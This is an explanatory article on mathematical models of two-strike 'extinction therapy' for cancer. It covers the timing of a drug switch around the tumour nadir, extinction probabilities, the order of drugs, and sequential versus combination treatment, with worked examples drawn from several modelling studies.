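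Neufeld, von Witt and colleagues (2017), in *The role of Allee effect in modelling post resection recurrence of glioblastoma*, concluded that the Allee effect in glioblastoma is probably weak. They found that cells from two other glioblastoma lines also multiplied more slowly when they were sparse. They then modelled an operation that removes the visible tumour and leaves a thin scatter of cells in the surrounding brain. Without an Allee effect, surgery did not delay the spread of the tumour at all, which is unrealistic. With a threshold, a thorough enough operation would cure the patient, but such cures are very rare in glioblastoma.

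That argument rules out a high threshold more firmly than a low one. Surgery may leave too many cells to get below a low threshold, and a second strike might then succeed. If the effect is weak, though, killing more of the remaining cells mostly delays recurrence. In the borderline case between weak and strong, Neufeld and colleagues calculated that the delay is proportional to 1/δ², where δ is the density of tumour cells at the edge of the operation. Halving that density quadruples the delay but doesn't prevent recurrence.

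### Making small groups more fragile

The strength of an Allee effect also depends on conditions, which matters for the choice of second strike. Cancer cells in a dish with plenty of food have little need of one another. *Cancer cell cooperation* (Sebens, Philipp and Adam, 2025) describes experiments by Guzelsoy and colleagues in which starved cells released an enzyme, CNDP2. The enzyme breaks protein fragments in the cells' surroundings into amino acids that any nearby cell can absorb. Only dense populations benefited from this shared supply.

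The drug bestatin, which blocks the enzyme, stopped cells from living on the protein fragments and had significant effects against tumours in mice. When the researchers added free glutamine, one of the missing amino acids, the cells grew again, so the drug had not simply poisoned them. But glutamine is generally abundant in the body, and Sebens and colleagues noted that some tumours may not depend on this kind of sharing.

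Different kinds of cancer cell can also help one another grow when they are few. *Stronger Together*, by Compton, Mallo and Maley, reports that Hershey and colleagues found distinct lineages within a breast cancer cell line exchanging nutrients and other small molecules, which increased their growth at low density. A first strike that wiped out some of those lineages might leave the rest with a stronger Allee effect than before treatment, or it might equally leave a lineage that grows well alone.

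These findings suggest a second strike that raises the threshold, rather than reducing the number of cells as the simulated one did. Gatenby and colleagues proposed several treatments of this kind, including drugs that cut off a tumour's blood supply and drugs that interfere with its uptake of amino acids. Such a drug could look almost useless against a large tumour, whose cells have plenty of neighbours. Bestatin has had limited effectiveness on its own, according to the Association of American Universities, although doctors in Japan have long used it alongside chemotherapy. To test it as a second strike, researchers would have to give it after another treatment had left only small, scattered groups of cells.

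## When should the second strike fall?

In the 2020 simulation, the weak second strike worked best while the tumour was still shrinking. No simulated cell could resist that strike, and the Allee effect eliminated the survivors. In Patil and colleagues' model, by contrast, some cells resist the second drug before treatment begins, and isolated cells grow as well as crowded ones. They found that the best time to switch drugs is very close to the nadir, and that switching slightly late is usually better than switching early.

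### Four types of cell and a switching time

The model groups cancer cells by the drugs they resist. The doctor gives the first drug until a chosen switching time, then replaces it with the second. The table shows the daily rate at which each group grows or shrinks, using the default values from the first section and leaving out competition between cells.

| Type of cell | Number at the start | Under the first drug | Under the second drug |
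|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitive to both drugs | 1,000,000 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Resistant to the first drug only | 100 | +0.4 | −1.6 |
| Resistant to the second drug only | 100 | −1.6 | +0.4 |
| Resistant to both drugs | 0 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

Cells that resist only one drug decline under the other. Resistance halves their division rate to 0.5 per day, and the other drug adds 2.0 to their death rate of 0.1, so their per-capita growth rate is 0.5 − 0.1 − 2.0 = −1.6 per day.

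Every day, 2.5 cells per million become resistant to the first drug and another 2.5 per million to the second. No single mutation protects against both, so a cell needs two to survive the whole treatment. Patil and colleagues assumed that no cell had both mutations when treatment began. By their equations, a tumour has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of producing a double mutant as it grows from one sensitive cell to a million. If a double mutant did establish itself, neither drug could kill its descendants, so the switching time would make no difference.

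They were more pessimistic about cells that resist one drug. Under the model's rules, a tumour of a million cells would contain about five cells resistant to each drug, but they started with 100 of each to allow for patients whose earlier treatments had favoured resistant cells.

### The extinction formula

Once the doctor has switched, the tumour can recover only through cells that resist the second drug. A rescue lineage is a family of such cells that escapes dying out by chance and regrows the tumour. Let *M* be the number of rescue lineages to expect, on average, for a given switching time. If the lineages arise rarely and independently, their number in any one patient follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare random events. The probability that there are none is then

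P(extinction) = e^(−M)

When *M* is 1, the tumour dies out 37% of the time. When *M* is 0.01, it dies out 99% of the time. For a switch at time τ,

M = p × [ R₂(τ) + ∫₀^τ μ(R₁ + R₂) dt + ∫_τ^∞ μ(S + R₁) dt ]

Here *S* is the number of sensitive cells, *R₁* the number that resist only the first drug, *R₂* the number that resist only the second, and *μ* the mutation rate. The bracket adds up every cell that could start a rescue lineage:

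- R₂(τ) counts the cells that already resist the second drug when the doctor switches to it.
- The integral from 0 to τ counts the double mutants that arise while the patient is still taking the first drug.
- The integral from τ onwards counts the cells that become resistant to the second drug after the switch, before that drug has killed the cells they come from.

The factor *p* is the probability that any one of these cells founds a lasting lineage rather than dying out by chance. As the first section showed, a resistant cell in this example has a 0.2 chance of leaving no lasting descendants, so *p* is 0.8. Patil and colleagues used an approximation that puts *p* at 0.74, which raises the chances of extinction below by up to three percentage points.

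### Day 3 and day 15

Suppose the doctor switches on day 3. The tumour has shrunk to about 37,200 cells, of which nearly 36,900 are sensitive to both drugs. The 100 cells that resisted the second drug at the start have fallen to 0.82 on average, and new mutations have added 0.14, so R₂ is about 0.97.

The other terms are smaller. The patient has taken the first drug for only three days, and the expected number of double mutants is 0.002. After the switch, the sensitive cells decline at 1.1 per day, so they live for a total of another 36,900 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 33,500 cell-days. At 2.5 mutants per million cell-days, they produce on average 0.084 cells that resist the second drug. The bracket comes to 1.05, *M* is 0.84, and the chance of extinction is e^(−0.84), or 43%.

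Now suppose the doctor waits until day 15. The tumour has passed its nadir and grown back to about 41,000 cells, slightly more than on day 3. Almost all of them resist the first drug and are sensitive to the second. The cells that resisted only the second drug are gone. The danger now comes from mutations among the survivors. Over about 102,000 cell-days under the first drug, they have produced 0.26 double mutants on average, and they will produce another 0.06 while the second drug kills them. *M* is 0.26, and the chance of extinction is 77%.

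The same calculation for other days gives this table. The three middle columns give the expected number of rescue lineages from each source, and *M* is their sum.

| Day of switch | Cells in the tumour | Cells already resistant to the second drug only | Double mutants from the first strike | Mutants arising after the switch | Chance of extinction |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 37,200 | 0.773 | 0.001 | 0.067 | 43% |
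| 5 | 4,800 | 0.042 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 95% |
| 6.8 (nadir) | 2,100 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 99% |
| 10 | 5,600 | under 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.007 | 97% |
| 15 | 41,000 | under 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.051 | 77% |
| 20 | 303,000 | under 0.001 | 1.515 | 0.379 | 15% |
| 23 | 1,006,000 | under 0.001 | 5.030 | 1.258 | 0.2% |

By day 23 the tumour has returned to its original size. Waiting until then to give the second drug would be conventional sequential therapy, and it would cure about one patient in 500. The same two drugs in the same order would cure 99 in 100 if the second were given at the nadir.

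The chance of extinction is above 80% if the second strike falls between about day 4 and halfway through day 14. That period begins less than three days before the nadir and ends nearly eight days after it.

### Why late is usually better than early

Part of the reason is that the tumour shrinks faster than it regrows. The first drug reduces the sensitive cells at 1.1 per day, while the resistant ones grow at only 0.4 per day. The tumour has about 16,000 cells three days before the nadir, but only about 5,000 three days after it. Switching three days early gives a 77% chance of extinction, compared with 97% for switching three days late. Patil and colleagues point out that switching early would work better in a tumour whose resistant cells grow faster than the drug clears the sensitive ones.

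Day 15 beats day 3 because of the cells that resist the second drug. That difference in speed cannot be the reason, since the tumour is about the same size on both days. The first drug is still killing these cells on day 3, and a doctor who stops it then gives the last of them a chance to grow. If the tumour had contained none of them at the start, the chance of extinction on day 3 would be 83%, slightly better than on day 15. So the case for waiting is weaker if the patient's tumour had little resistance to the second drug to begin with.

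The cost of resistance matters for the same reason. It makes cells that resist only the second drug die off faster during the first strike. Without that cost, they would disappear no faster than the sensitive cells, and the best time to switch in this example would be more than a day after the nadir. With the cost, the best time is about six hours after the nadir, or about an hour before it if the tumour starts with five cells resistant to each drug instead of 100. Patil and colleagues concluded that the only robust finding is that the best time is close to the nadir, and that small changes in the numbers can move it from one side to the other.

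Switching too early also leads to a different kind of relapse than switching too late. In this example, nearly every relapse after a switch on day 3 would start with cells that resist only the second drug, so the doctor could go back to the first. After a switch on day 15, nearly every relapse would start with cells that resist both. *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer* recommends striking before resistance develops, partly to keep earlier drugs available. In the model, day 5 could be a compromise for doctors who value that option, because about 84% of the cells are still sensitive to the first drug and the chance of extinction is only four percentage points below its peak.

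Patil and colleagues checked the formula against simulations in which cells divide, mutate and die one at a time, with 100 runs for each switching size. The simulations included competition for space, and their results agreed closely with the formula in most cases. The main exception was that more tumours died out than the formula predicted when the drug was weak and there was no cost of resistance.

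The gap arises because surviving cells are often close relatives. An average of one resistant cell per patient may mean that half the patients have two and half have none, and those with none can be cured. In the worked example, allowing for this raises the chance for day 3 from 43% to about 49%, still far below the figure for day 15.

### Fifty simulated patients

A model built differently led to similar advice. In *Evolutionary rescue model informs strategies for driving cancer cell populations to extinction*, Dabi, Brown and colleagues (2026) simulated tumours that each grew from a single cell to about a million cells. The team included Gatenby and Brown, who had proposed extinction therapy in 2019.

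In each cycle of this simulation, every cell divides, each daughter may acquire a mutation that fully protects it against one of the drugs, and some cells then die. A fifth die even without treatment. In the main runs, each drug also killed three-quarters of the cells sensitive to it. A sensitive population therefore shrinks by 60% per cycle during treatment (2 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4), while a resistant one grows by 60%. Without treatment, resistant and sensitive cells grow at the same rate, and there is no Allee effect. As in the model of Patil and colleagues, the first drug stops when the second begins.

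Dabi and colleagues tried switching after 1 to 20 cycles, with mutation rates from 2 to 62 per million, and ran each combination 100 times. Switching after one cycle usually failed. Switching generally worked best after seven to nine cycles, and longer delays reduced success. At low mutation rates, missing the best time by a cycle or two made little difference. At high mutation rates, success dropped quickly on either side of the best time, and even a well-timed switch failed more often.

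They then ran a trial on 50 simulated patients with different mutation rates and drug responses. For each patient they fixed every birth, death and mutation up to the switch, then simulated what followed 100 times. This let them compare many switch times in the same patient, which no clinical trial can do. With a mutation rate of 25 per million, switching at the nadir came within 3% of the best achievable result for about 70% of patients.

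In some of the other patients, a few cells that resisted the second drug were still alive at the nadir. Switching drugs then almost always failed. One or more further cycles of the first drug often removed those cells, and the chance of extinction then rose sharply, even though the tumour as a whole had started to grow again.

A doctor would probably notice the nadir only after it had passed, so Dabi and colleagues also tested delayed switches on a separate set of simulated patients. Switching succeeded more than 90% of the time when the tumour had regrown by 10% from its nadir. When it had regrown by 150%, the success rate fell to about 80% and varied more between patients. Resistant cells in this model need only about two cycles to grow that much.

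Delaying the second strike matters less in the worked example, where regrowth of 150% reduces the chance of extinction only from 99% to 97%. Resistance slows cell growth in this example, and the mutation rate is near the bottom of the range that Dabi and colleagues explored.

### One resistant cell is usually enough

In these simulations, the strongest predictor of extinction was whether the tumour contained any cell resistant to the second drug at the switch. Dabi and colleagues compared several possible predictors across all the mutation rates and switching times. The share of runs with at least one such cell had a rank correlation of −0.996 with the chance of extinction, where −1 would mean that the two always moved in opposite directions. The correlation was −0.852 for tumour size and −0.537 for the average proportion of resistant cells.

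They also sorted the runs that switched at the best time by how common resistance to the second drug was.

| Share of cells resistant to the second drug at the switch | Tumours that died out |
|---|---:|
| None | 99% |
| Up to 0.1% | 6% |
| More than 0.1% | 0% |

One sentence in the paper's results states this relation backwards, with extinction very likely when resistant cells are present. The figures and the rest of the paper show the opposite.

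The 6% is about what one would expect if a single resistant cell was left. Let *q* be the probability that such a cell's lineage dies out. The cell divides, and each daughter either dies at once, with probability 0.2, or survives and has the same probability *q* that its lineage dies out. So q = (0.2 + 0.8q)², and the solution below 1 is 0.0625. For two resistant cells, the chance that both lineages die out is 0.4%.

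The best time to switch drugs is after seven to nine cycles. The first drug kills cells that resist only the second as fast as it kills any other sensitive cell. If a tumour began treatment with 100 of these cells, about one would remain after five cycles, and an average of 0.07 after eight. Switching too soon leaves some of the original cells alive, while waiting too long gives the regrowing tumour time to produce new ones by mutation.

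A tumour's size therefore matters mainly because it affects how many resistant cells the tumour is likely to contain. The early and late rows of the worked example fit this account. On day 3, about 92% of the expected rescue lineages come from cells that already resist the second drug. On day 15, about 80% come from double mutants that arose before the switch.

The sharp difference between having no resistant cells and having some may be partly due to the small size of the simulated tumour. In a tumour of 1,000 cells, a single resistant cell makes up 0.1%. A real tumour may have far more cells at its nadir, so resistance could be present at much lower levels. Dabi and colleagues acknowledged that the exact proportion might then matter more than it did in their simulations. But at the same proportion, a larger tumour also contains more resistant cells, each of which could start a relapse.

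Resistance in these runs was all or nothing, whereas in the 2020 simulation it built up gradually. Dabi and colleagues repeated the work with mutations that each provided about a tenth of full resistance. There was still a best time to switch, and missing it slightly did less harm. But at high mutation rates, fewer tumours died out than in the original runs.

### Switching drugs or adding one

Patil and colleagues disagreed with the 2020 paper about early strikes. They attributed this mainly to the Allee effect and to the 2020 paper's model of the second strike, in which the first drug continued after that strike. In the two later models, an early switch stops the first drug while it is still killing cells, including the ones most likely to cause a relapse.

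In the worked example, switching to the second drug on day 3 gives a 43% chance of extinction. Continuing the first drug as well would raise the chance to 99.8%, because only double mutants could survive. This assumes the patient can tolerate both drugs at full strength, but doctors often give them separately because patients can't.

The advice to err on the late side therefore applies to schedules that replace one drug with another. The 2019 plan for prostate cancer is a mixed case, because adding abiraterone early would not release the cells that the continuing hormone treatment was holding back.

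All three studies conclude that waiting for a visible relapse is a mistake. They differ on when to strike within a short period around the nadir, while conventional sequential therapy switches treatments long after it.

### Finding the nadir

The worked example begins with a million cells, which would weigh only about a milligram, too little for a scan to show reliably. The tumour reaches its nadir well after it has disappeared from scans. Growth is also slow just after the nadir, as Dabi and colleagues note, and by the time a doctor can be sure the tumour is growing again, it may be too late to switch.

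Blood tests can detect smaller amounts of cancer, but they also have a detection limit. In the worked example, a test that could detect any tumour of more than 40,000 cells would turn negative just before day 3 and positive again just before day 15. Switching at the first negative result would give about a 40% chance of success. Waiting for the test to turn positive again would give about 78%, and switching four days after the first negative result would give about 99%.

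This complicates the 2019 proposal, which recommended starting a new treatment as soon as the first drug produced a remission. The tumour may still be far above its nadir then, so replacing the first drug with the second may be premature. The risk is smaller if the tumour has little resistance to the second drug, or if the first drug continues.

Doctors could instead switch drugs when the tumour shrinks to a chosen size, but that size must not be too small. In almost all the simulations by Patil and colleagues in which the chosen size was below the nadir, the tumour never became that small, so the switch never happened and the tumour regrew under the first drug.

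Patil and colleagues suggested timing the switch in prostate cancer by PSA, a measure of tumour size, but PSA can be slow to respond. *Combined ctDNA and serum PSA for dynamic monitoring of metastatic prostate cancer* compared PSA with circulating tumour DNA, fragments that cancer cells release into the blood. At the first cycle of treatment, only five of 110 patients had a PSA below 0.2 nanograms per millilitre. PSA at that point had no clear association with survival, but patients with detectable tumour DNA died at about two and a half times the rate of the others.

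*Circulating tumour DNA in mCRPC* (metastatic prostate cancer that grows despite hormone treatment) reports that tumour DNA has a half-life in the blood of only one or two hours, so a sample reflects what the tumour is releasing now. But doctors have no standard threshold for how large a fall in tumour DNA matters. *The role of multimodality imaging in selection, response assessment, and follow-up* also points out that a small tumour may release too little DNA for a reliable test. The test is therefore least dependable near the nadir, which is when it matters most for extinction therapy.

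Another approach is to predict the nadir from measurements taken while the tumour is still visible. Patil and colleagues suggested measuring how quickly the tumour shrinks, and estimating the number and growth rate of resistant cells from DNA sequencing or from cells grown in the laboratory. If the sensitive cells shrink at rate *α* from a starting number *S₀*, and the resistant cells grow at rate *β* from *R₀*, the nadir comes at

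t = ln(αS₀ / βR₀) / (α + β)

With the example's values, this gives 6.8 days. (*R₀* is 101.7 instead of 100 to allow for mutations early in the first strike.) Because the formula contains a logarithm, a large error in the number of resistant cells causes only a modest error in the date. If the tumour had 10 resistant cells instead of 100, the nadir would come about a day and a half later.

An error of that size would matter little in the worked example, where the chance of extinction exceeds 80% for more than ten days. But if the mutation rate were ten times higher, that period would shrink to about three days, and the chance at the nadir would fall to 87%. A doctor treating a cancer that mutates quickly would need a more accurate prediction and gain less from it.

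If hospitals cannot make predictions for each patient, Patil and colleagues suggest finding the fixed schedule that works best for a whole group. Some patients would then switch before their own nadir and others after it. If most of the patients' tumours shrink faster than they regrow, the group's switch date should be somewhat later than the average nadir.

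## Which strike should be stronger, and how large a population can be cleared?

The two recent models agree closely on when to switch drugs but seem to support opposite advice on which drug to give first. Dabi and colleagues found that the stronger drug should come first, while Patil and colleagues found that a weaker first drug can make an early switch less risky. The two groups judged success differently. Dabi and colleagues compared the chance of extinction when the doctor switches at the best possible time, and Patil and colleagues also asked how wide a range of tumour sizes would give at least an 80% chance of extinction.

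### The case for the stronger drug first

Dabi and colleagues compared a drug that kills 75% of sensitive cells in each cycle with one that kills 65%. With a mutation rate of 30 per million, they got these results:

| Killed by first drug | Killed by second drug | Best time to switch | Tumours that died out |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 75% | 75% | After 7 cycles | 81% |
| 75% | 65% | After 7 cycles | 81% |
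| 65% | 75% | After 11 cycles | 61% |

Weakening the first drug lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points, while weakening the second made almost no difference. The first drug has to shrink the whole tumour and remove the cells that resist the second drug. Allowing for cell division and natural deaths, each cycle of the stronger drug leaves 40% of the sensitive cells, and each cycle of the weaker one leaves 56%. A thousandfold reduction therefore takes about seven and a half cycles with the stronger drug and about twelve with the weaker. During the extra cycles, cells that resist the first drug multiply nearly eightfold, and each new cell may carry a mutation that also protects it against the second.

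Few cells are left when the second drug begins. A weaker second drug takes a little longer to kill them, but a population that small produces few mutants in that time. The advantage of making the first drug the stronger one grew with the mutation rate.

### When a weaker first drug helps

In Patil and colleagues' model, a strong drug adds 2.0 per day to the death rate of sensitive cells and a weak one adds 1.2. The table shows the worked example from the earlier sections with either a strong or a weak first drug, followed by a strong second drug.

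| When the doctor switches | Strong drug first | Weak drug first |
|---|---:|---:|
| When the tumour shrinks to 100,000 cells | 4% (day 2) | 48% (day 8) |
| When it shrinks to 40,000 cells | 40% (day 3) | 78% (day 12) |
| At the best time | 99% (day 7) | 79% (day 13) |

A doctor who switches too early, at a fixed tumour size, does much better with the weak drug, because resistance slows cell division. Under the strong drug, fully sensitive cells decline at 1.1 per day, and the slower-dividing cells that resist only the second drug decline at 1.6. Under the weak drug, the rates are 0.3 and 0.8. By the time the sensitive cells have fallen tenfold, the strong drug has reduced the original cells resistant to the second drug about 30-fold, and the weak drug has reduced them more than 400-fold. The tumour takes longer to shrink to a given size under the weak drug, which gives these cells more time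 to die out.

Using the weak drug first lowers the best achievable chance of extinction, because the tumour's nadir is about 39,000 cells, compared with 2,100 with the strong drug, and more cells are left to mutate. The table leaves out competition for space, which slows cell division in a full-sized tumour and so helps the weak drug. Patil and colleagues included competition and found a best chance of 94% with the weak drug first, compared with 99% with two strong drugs.

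The advantage depends on the assumptions that resistance reduces a cell's fitness and that many cells already resist the second drug when treatment begins. If resistance doesn't reduce fitness, those cells decline no faster than the rest of the tumour, whichever drug the patient takes. In the worked example, the weak drug would then never shrink the tumour below about 176,000 cells. If no cells resist the second drug at the start, there are few resistant cells to remove during the extra time. The tumours that Dabi and colleagues simulated often contained such cells, but resistance did not reduce their fitness. They acknowledged that a reduction in fitness might change their result.

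Even with both assumptions, a weak first drug helps only if the doctor switches by tumour size, and does so before the nadir. If the doctor switched on day 5 whatever the size, the chance of extinction would be 95% with the strong drug and 7% with the weak one. A size target is also riskier with a weak drug. The 40,000-cell target in the table is barely above the nadir, so with slightly more resistance the tumour would never shrink to it. A doctor who can predict the nadir reasonably well should therefore start with the stronger drug. The weaker one makes more sense if the patient can't tolerate the stronger drug for long, or if a test can guide the switch only while the tumour is fairly large.

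### What happens without a cost of resistance

Extinction therapy can work even if resistance doesn't reduce a cell's fitness. In the worked example with two strong drugs, removing the loss of fitness lowers the best chance of extinction from 99% to about 79%. Waiting until the tumour had returned to its original size would still cure only about 1% of patients.

Patil and colleagues found one situation in which a cost of resistance makes the outcome slightly worse. If the doctor misses the nadir and switches treatment when the tumour has regrown to 303,000 cells, the chance of extinction is 15% with the cost and about 25% without it. The cost slows regrowth, so the tumour has more time to produce double mutants before it reaches that size. But the slower tumour takes until day 20 to get there, compared with nine days for the other, and for any fixed switching date the cost helps the patient.

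### How large a tumour two strikes can clear

Patil and colleagues calculated that a switch at the nadir gives a 95% chance of extinction only if the tumour begins with no more than about 7 million cells. A single drug gives the same chance only for tumours a thousand to ten thousand times smaller, or roughly 700 to 7,000 cells. If the tumour begins with more than 100 million cells, the chance never exceeds 40%, no matter when the doctor switches.

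A gram of tumour can hold up to a billion cells, so 7 million cells weigh about seven milligrams and 100 million weigh a tenth of a gram. Many metastatic cancers weigh more than 100 grams in total, far above the sizes at which these two strikes would probably work.

The chance of extinction falls steeply as the tumour gets larger because it equals e^(−M), where *M*, the expected number of rescue lineages, is proportional to the starting number of cells. If the tumour is ten times larger, the new chance is the old one to the tenth power. A 40% chance at 100 million cells becomes about one in 10,000 at a billion.

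Patil and colleagues replied that they had deliberately chosen pessimistic assumptions. If the tumour started with five cells per million resistant to each drug instead of 100, the expected number of rescue lineages at the nadir would fall about eightfold. Two strikes could then clear a tumour roughly eight times larger with the same chance of success, raising the limit from 7 million cells to between 50 and 60 million, which would still weigh much less than a gram.

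They also left out Allee effects, which would help, although there is little laboratory evidence for strong ones. Faster cell turnover might help as well. If sensitive cells divided at a rate of 1.4 per day and died at 0.5, they would grow at the same net rate as in the worked example. But if resistance still halved the division rate, a resistant cell would have a 29% chance of founding a lasting lineage, instead of 80%.

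None of this helps against cells that resist both drugs before treatment starts. A tumour of a million cells almost certainly contains none, but a tumour of a hundred billion would produce about three on average at the same mutation rate. No schedule of those two drugs can kill their descendants. Patil and colleagues suggested that when resistant cells are numerous and grow well, doctors might do better to aim for long-term control. One such approach is adaptive therapy, which adjusts treatment to contain the tumour rather than eliminate it.

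### Three or more drugs

A third drug could kill cells that resist the first two. If resistance to it required a separate mutation, about one tumour in 24,000 would produce a cell resistant to all three drugs by the time it reached a hundred billion cells. Other cells could still become resistant during treatment, but they would need more mutations to survive the whole treatment.

Robert Noble, who led the study by Patil and colleagues, told ecancer that switching between three or more treatments might eliminate larger tumours. Dabi and colleagues also suggested adding drugs to the sequence for large tumours and compared this to the three-stage treatment of childhood leukaemia. Neither group simulated a third strike. Patil and colleagues left open whether a doctor should keep switching to new drugs or alternate between two.

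The calculations also become harder with every added drug. *Optimal treatment and stochastic modeling of heterogeneous tumors* (Badri and Leder, 2016) describes a general model in which each type of cell resists a different set of drugs. The number of types doubles with each drug, from four with two drugs to 1,024 with ten. Badri and Leder considered finding the best schedule for many drugs an unsolved problem.

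### Going back to the first drug

Mathematicians have studied alternation between two drugs for much longer. In 1979, Goldie and Coldman published a model that linked a tumour's drug response to its mutation rate. *Treatment of evolving cancers will require dynamic decision support* reports that they later proved doctors should alternate two equally effective drugs rapidly if the drugs are too toxic to give together. The aim was to keep the number of cells resistant to either drug small, so that a cell resistant to both was less likely to appear.

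*Optimal policies of non-cross-resistant chemotherapy on Goldie and Coldman's cancer model* (Chen, Kuo and Luh, 2013) recalculates one of the original examples. A tumour starts treatment with ten billion cells, of which about 230,000 resist only the first drug and another 230,000 resist only the second. In each three-week cycle, the chosen drug kills 99% of the cells that are sensitive to it, and the surviving population then grows by about 50%. Resistant cells grow as fast as sensitive ones.

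| Schedule over ten cycles | Chance of no double mutant |
|---|---:|
| Alternate every cycle | 57% |
| Switch every three cycles | 37% |
| Switch once, after five cycles | 14% |

No schedule could do better than 64%, because 36% of such tumours already contain a double mutant before treatment. During five cycles of the first drug, the cells that resist it grow from 230,000 to 1.7 million. If the drugs alternate, the second drug kills 99% of these cells after they have grown for only one cycle.

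Under continuous treatment with the first drug, the tumour is smallest in the third cycle, so switching every three cycles puts the first switch close to this nadir. Alternating every cycle still works much better. In the two-strike models, the first drug never returns, so a cell that resists only the second drug can regrow the tumour. A doctor who alternates returns to the first drug three weeks later and kills most of those cells. Using Chen and colleagues' figures, if a doctor could switch only once, the best time would be after four cycles, which would clear the tumour about 25% of the time.

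Both results are for a tumour a hundred times larger than the 100 million cells at which Patil and colleagues found that the chance of clearing it was capped at 40%. Their limit is therefore not general. The drugs in this example are much more powerful relative to the tumour's growth, cutting the number of sensitive cells about 67-fold per cycle while resistant cells increase by half.

Strict alternation is not always best when the drugs or mutation rates differ. Chen and colleagues proved that if both drugs kill fully sensitive cells equally well, in each cycle the doctor should choose the drug that leaves the lowest risk of a new double mutant. In one example, 7.3 million cells resisted the first drug and only 23,000 resisted the second. The best schedule started with the second drug and used it in seven of the ten cycles. It gave an 8% chance of avoiding double mutants, compared with 3%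 for strict alternation starting with the first drug.

Another proposal, the "worst drug rule", grew out of work by the biostatistician Roger Day. According to *Cisplatin and vinorelbine followed by ifosfamide plus epirubicin vs the opposite sequence*, doctors should give more of the weaker drug, or give it first, because the cells most likely to make treatment fail are those that resist the better drug. The simulations by Dabi and colleagues contradict the advice to give the weaker drug first, at least when the doctor switches drugs only once.

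More recent work considers collateral sensitivity, in which resistance to one drug makes a cell more vulnerable to another. In a model of tumour growth described by Mathematical Oncology (2025), the order of the drugs mattered only if one drug changed the cells' response to the other. Collateral sensitivity delayed relapse and made extinction more likely. *Optimization of sequential therapies to maximize extinction of resistant bacteria* (2025) examined repeated switching between two antibiotics when resistance to either one makes bacteria more vulnerable to the other. More switches steadily raised the chance of extinction, but the populations that survived were more likely to resist both drugs. A doctor using this schedule would have to weigh a better chance of cure against the risk of leaving an infection that neither drug could treat.

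Early trials of alternating chemotherapy did not show a clear benefit. In *CMF vs alternating CMF/EV in the adjuvant treatment of operable breast cancer*, 115 patients received a standard drug combination after surgery and 105 alternated it with another. Survival did not differ significantly, and 41% of the alternating group had nerve-related side effects, compared with none of the standard group. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and it alternated treatments on a fixed timetable rather than switching at the nadir.

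## Is it better to strike in sequence or all at once?

A doctor with two drugs could give them in turn, or give both from the start as combination therapy. If cells become resistant to each drug through a separate mutation, a cell needs both mutations to survive the combination, and very few cells have both. Giving the drugs in turn lets cells that resist the first one survive and multiply, which is the most serious objection to extinction therapy.

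### The arithmetic of double resistance

Suppose a tumour contains a billion cells, and each cell has a one-in-a-million chance of resisting drug A and a separate one-in-a-million chance of resisting drug B. About 1,000 cells then resist A, and another 1,000 resist B. If the doctor gives both drugs together, each drug kills the cells that resist only the other. A cell must resist both to survive, and the chance of that is one in a trillion, so only about one tumour in a thousand contains such a cell.

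If the doctor gives A alone, the 1,000 cells that resist it keep dividing. Suppose each of their descendants also has a one-in-a-million chance of resisting B. If the doctor switches to B when there are 10,000 of these cells, there is about a 1% chance that one of them resists both drugs. If the doctor waits until there are a billion, about 1,000 of them will resist both. Switching promptly avoids most of the harm of treating in sequence, but failure is still about ten times as likely as with the combination.

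Now suppose one further mutation protects against both drugs, and one cell in ten million has it. The tumour contains about 100 such cells, 100,000 times the number expected from separate mutations. Although the shared mutation is ten times rarer than resistance to either drug alone, it accounts for almost all the cells that resist both.

### Estimates from patients

*Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy* (Bozic, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) bases the classic version of this argument on measurements from patients. The researchers followed 68 tumours in 20 people with melanoma, a skin cancer, who were taking vemurafenib, which blocks the protein BRAF. Untreated tumours grew by about 1% a day, and the median tumour shrank by about 3% a day during treatment.

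In their model, cells divide at a rate of *b* = 0.14 per day and die at *d* = 0.13. About 50 different mutations can defeat a typical targeted drug, and each arises at a rate *u* of about one in a billion. In a tumour of *M* cells, the share that carries any particular one of these mutations is roughly

μ = (u/s) × ln(Ms), where s = 1 − d/b

Here *s* is the chance, about 7%, that a single cell founds a lasting lineage. If *n₁* mutations defeat only the first drug and *n₂* defeat only the second, the expected number of cells that resist both is about M × n₁ × n₂ × μ². If *n₁₂* mutations each defeat both drugs, the expected number is about M × n₁₂ × μ, regardless of *n₁* and *n₂*.

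For a tumour of a billion cells, *μ* is about one in four million. If 50 mutations confer resistance to each drug and none confers resistance to both, the expected number of doubly resistant cells is 0.16. If just one mutation confers resistance to both, the expected number rises to about 250.

Bozic and colleagues then calculated how likely treatment was to fail in 22 patients with pancreatic cancer, bowel cancer or melanoma, who each had between about one billion and 260 billion cancer cells. One drug alone would fail in all of them. With two drugs, if no single mutation gave resistance to both, the chance of failure ranged from 0.1% to 28%, depending mainly on how much cancer the patient had. If one such mutation existed, the chance was at least 68% for every patient and almost 100% for 19 of them.

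They also concluded that giving two drugs together is much more effective than giving them in sequence. Martin Nowak, one of the researchers, said in Harvard's *New plan of attack in cancer fight* that failing to give the drugs simultaneously "guarantees treatment failure".

That is true of conventional sequential therapy, but an early switch can work if the tumour is small enough. The table below uses the rates from Bozic and colleagues and assumes that 50 mutations confer resistance to each drug, with none conferring resistance to both. The figures for sequential treatment come from putting those rates into the extinction formula of Patil and colleagues.

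| Cells at the start | Both drugs together | One switch at the best time | One switch after the tumour has fully regrown |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 billion | 99.9% | About 95% | Practically 0% |
| 100 billion | 88% | Under 1% | Practically 0% |

Two strikes in sequence can clear a larger tumour here than in Patil and colleagues' examples, because resistance arises much less often and a resistant cell has only a 7% chance of founding a lasting lineage, compared with 80% in theirs. But for a patient with 100 billion cancer cells, giving both drugs at once is far better, provided the patient can take them together and no single mutation makes cells resistant to both.

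### A direct comparison

Dabi and colleagues simulated both schedules with the same model. In the combination, both drugs acted in every cycle until the tumour died out or recovered, whereas in the 2020 simulation the second drug acted only once. In the sequence, each drug killed 90% of sensitive cells per cycle, and the researchers switched drugs at the time that worked best. Without cross-resistance, the combination beat this sequence whenever each drug in it killed at least 45% of sensitive cells per cycle.

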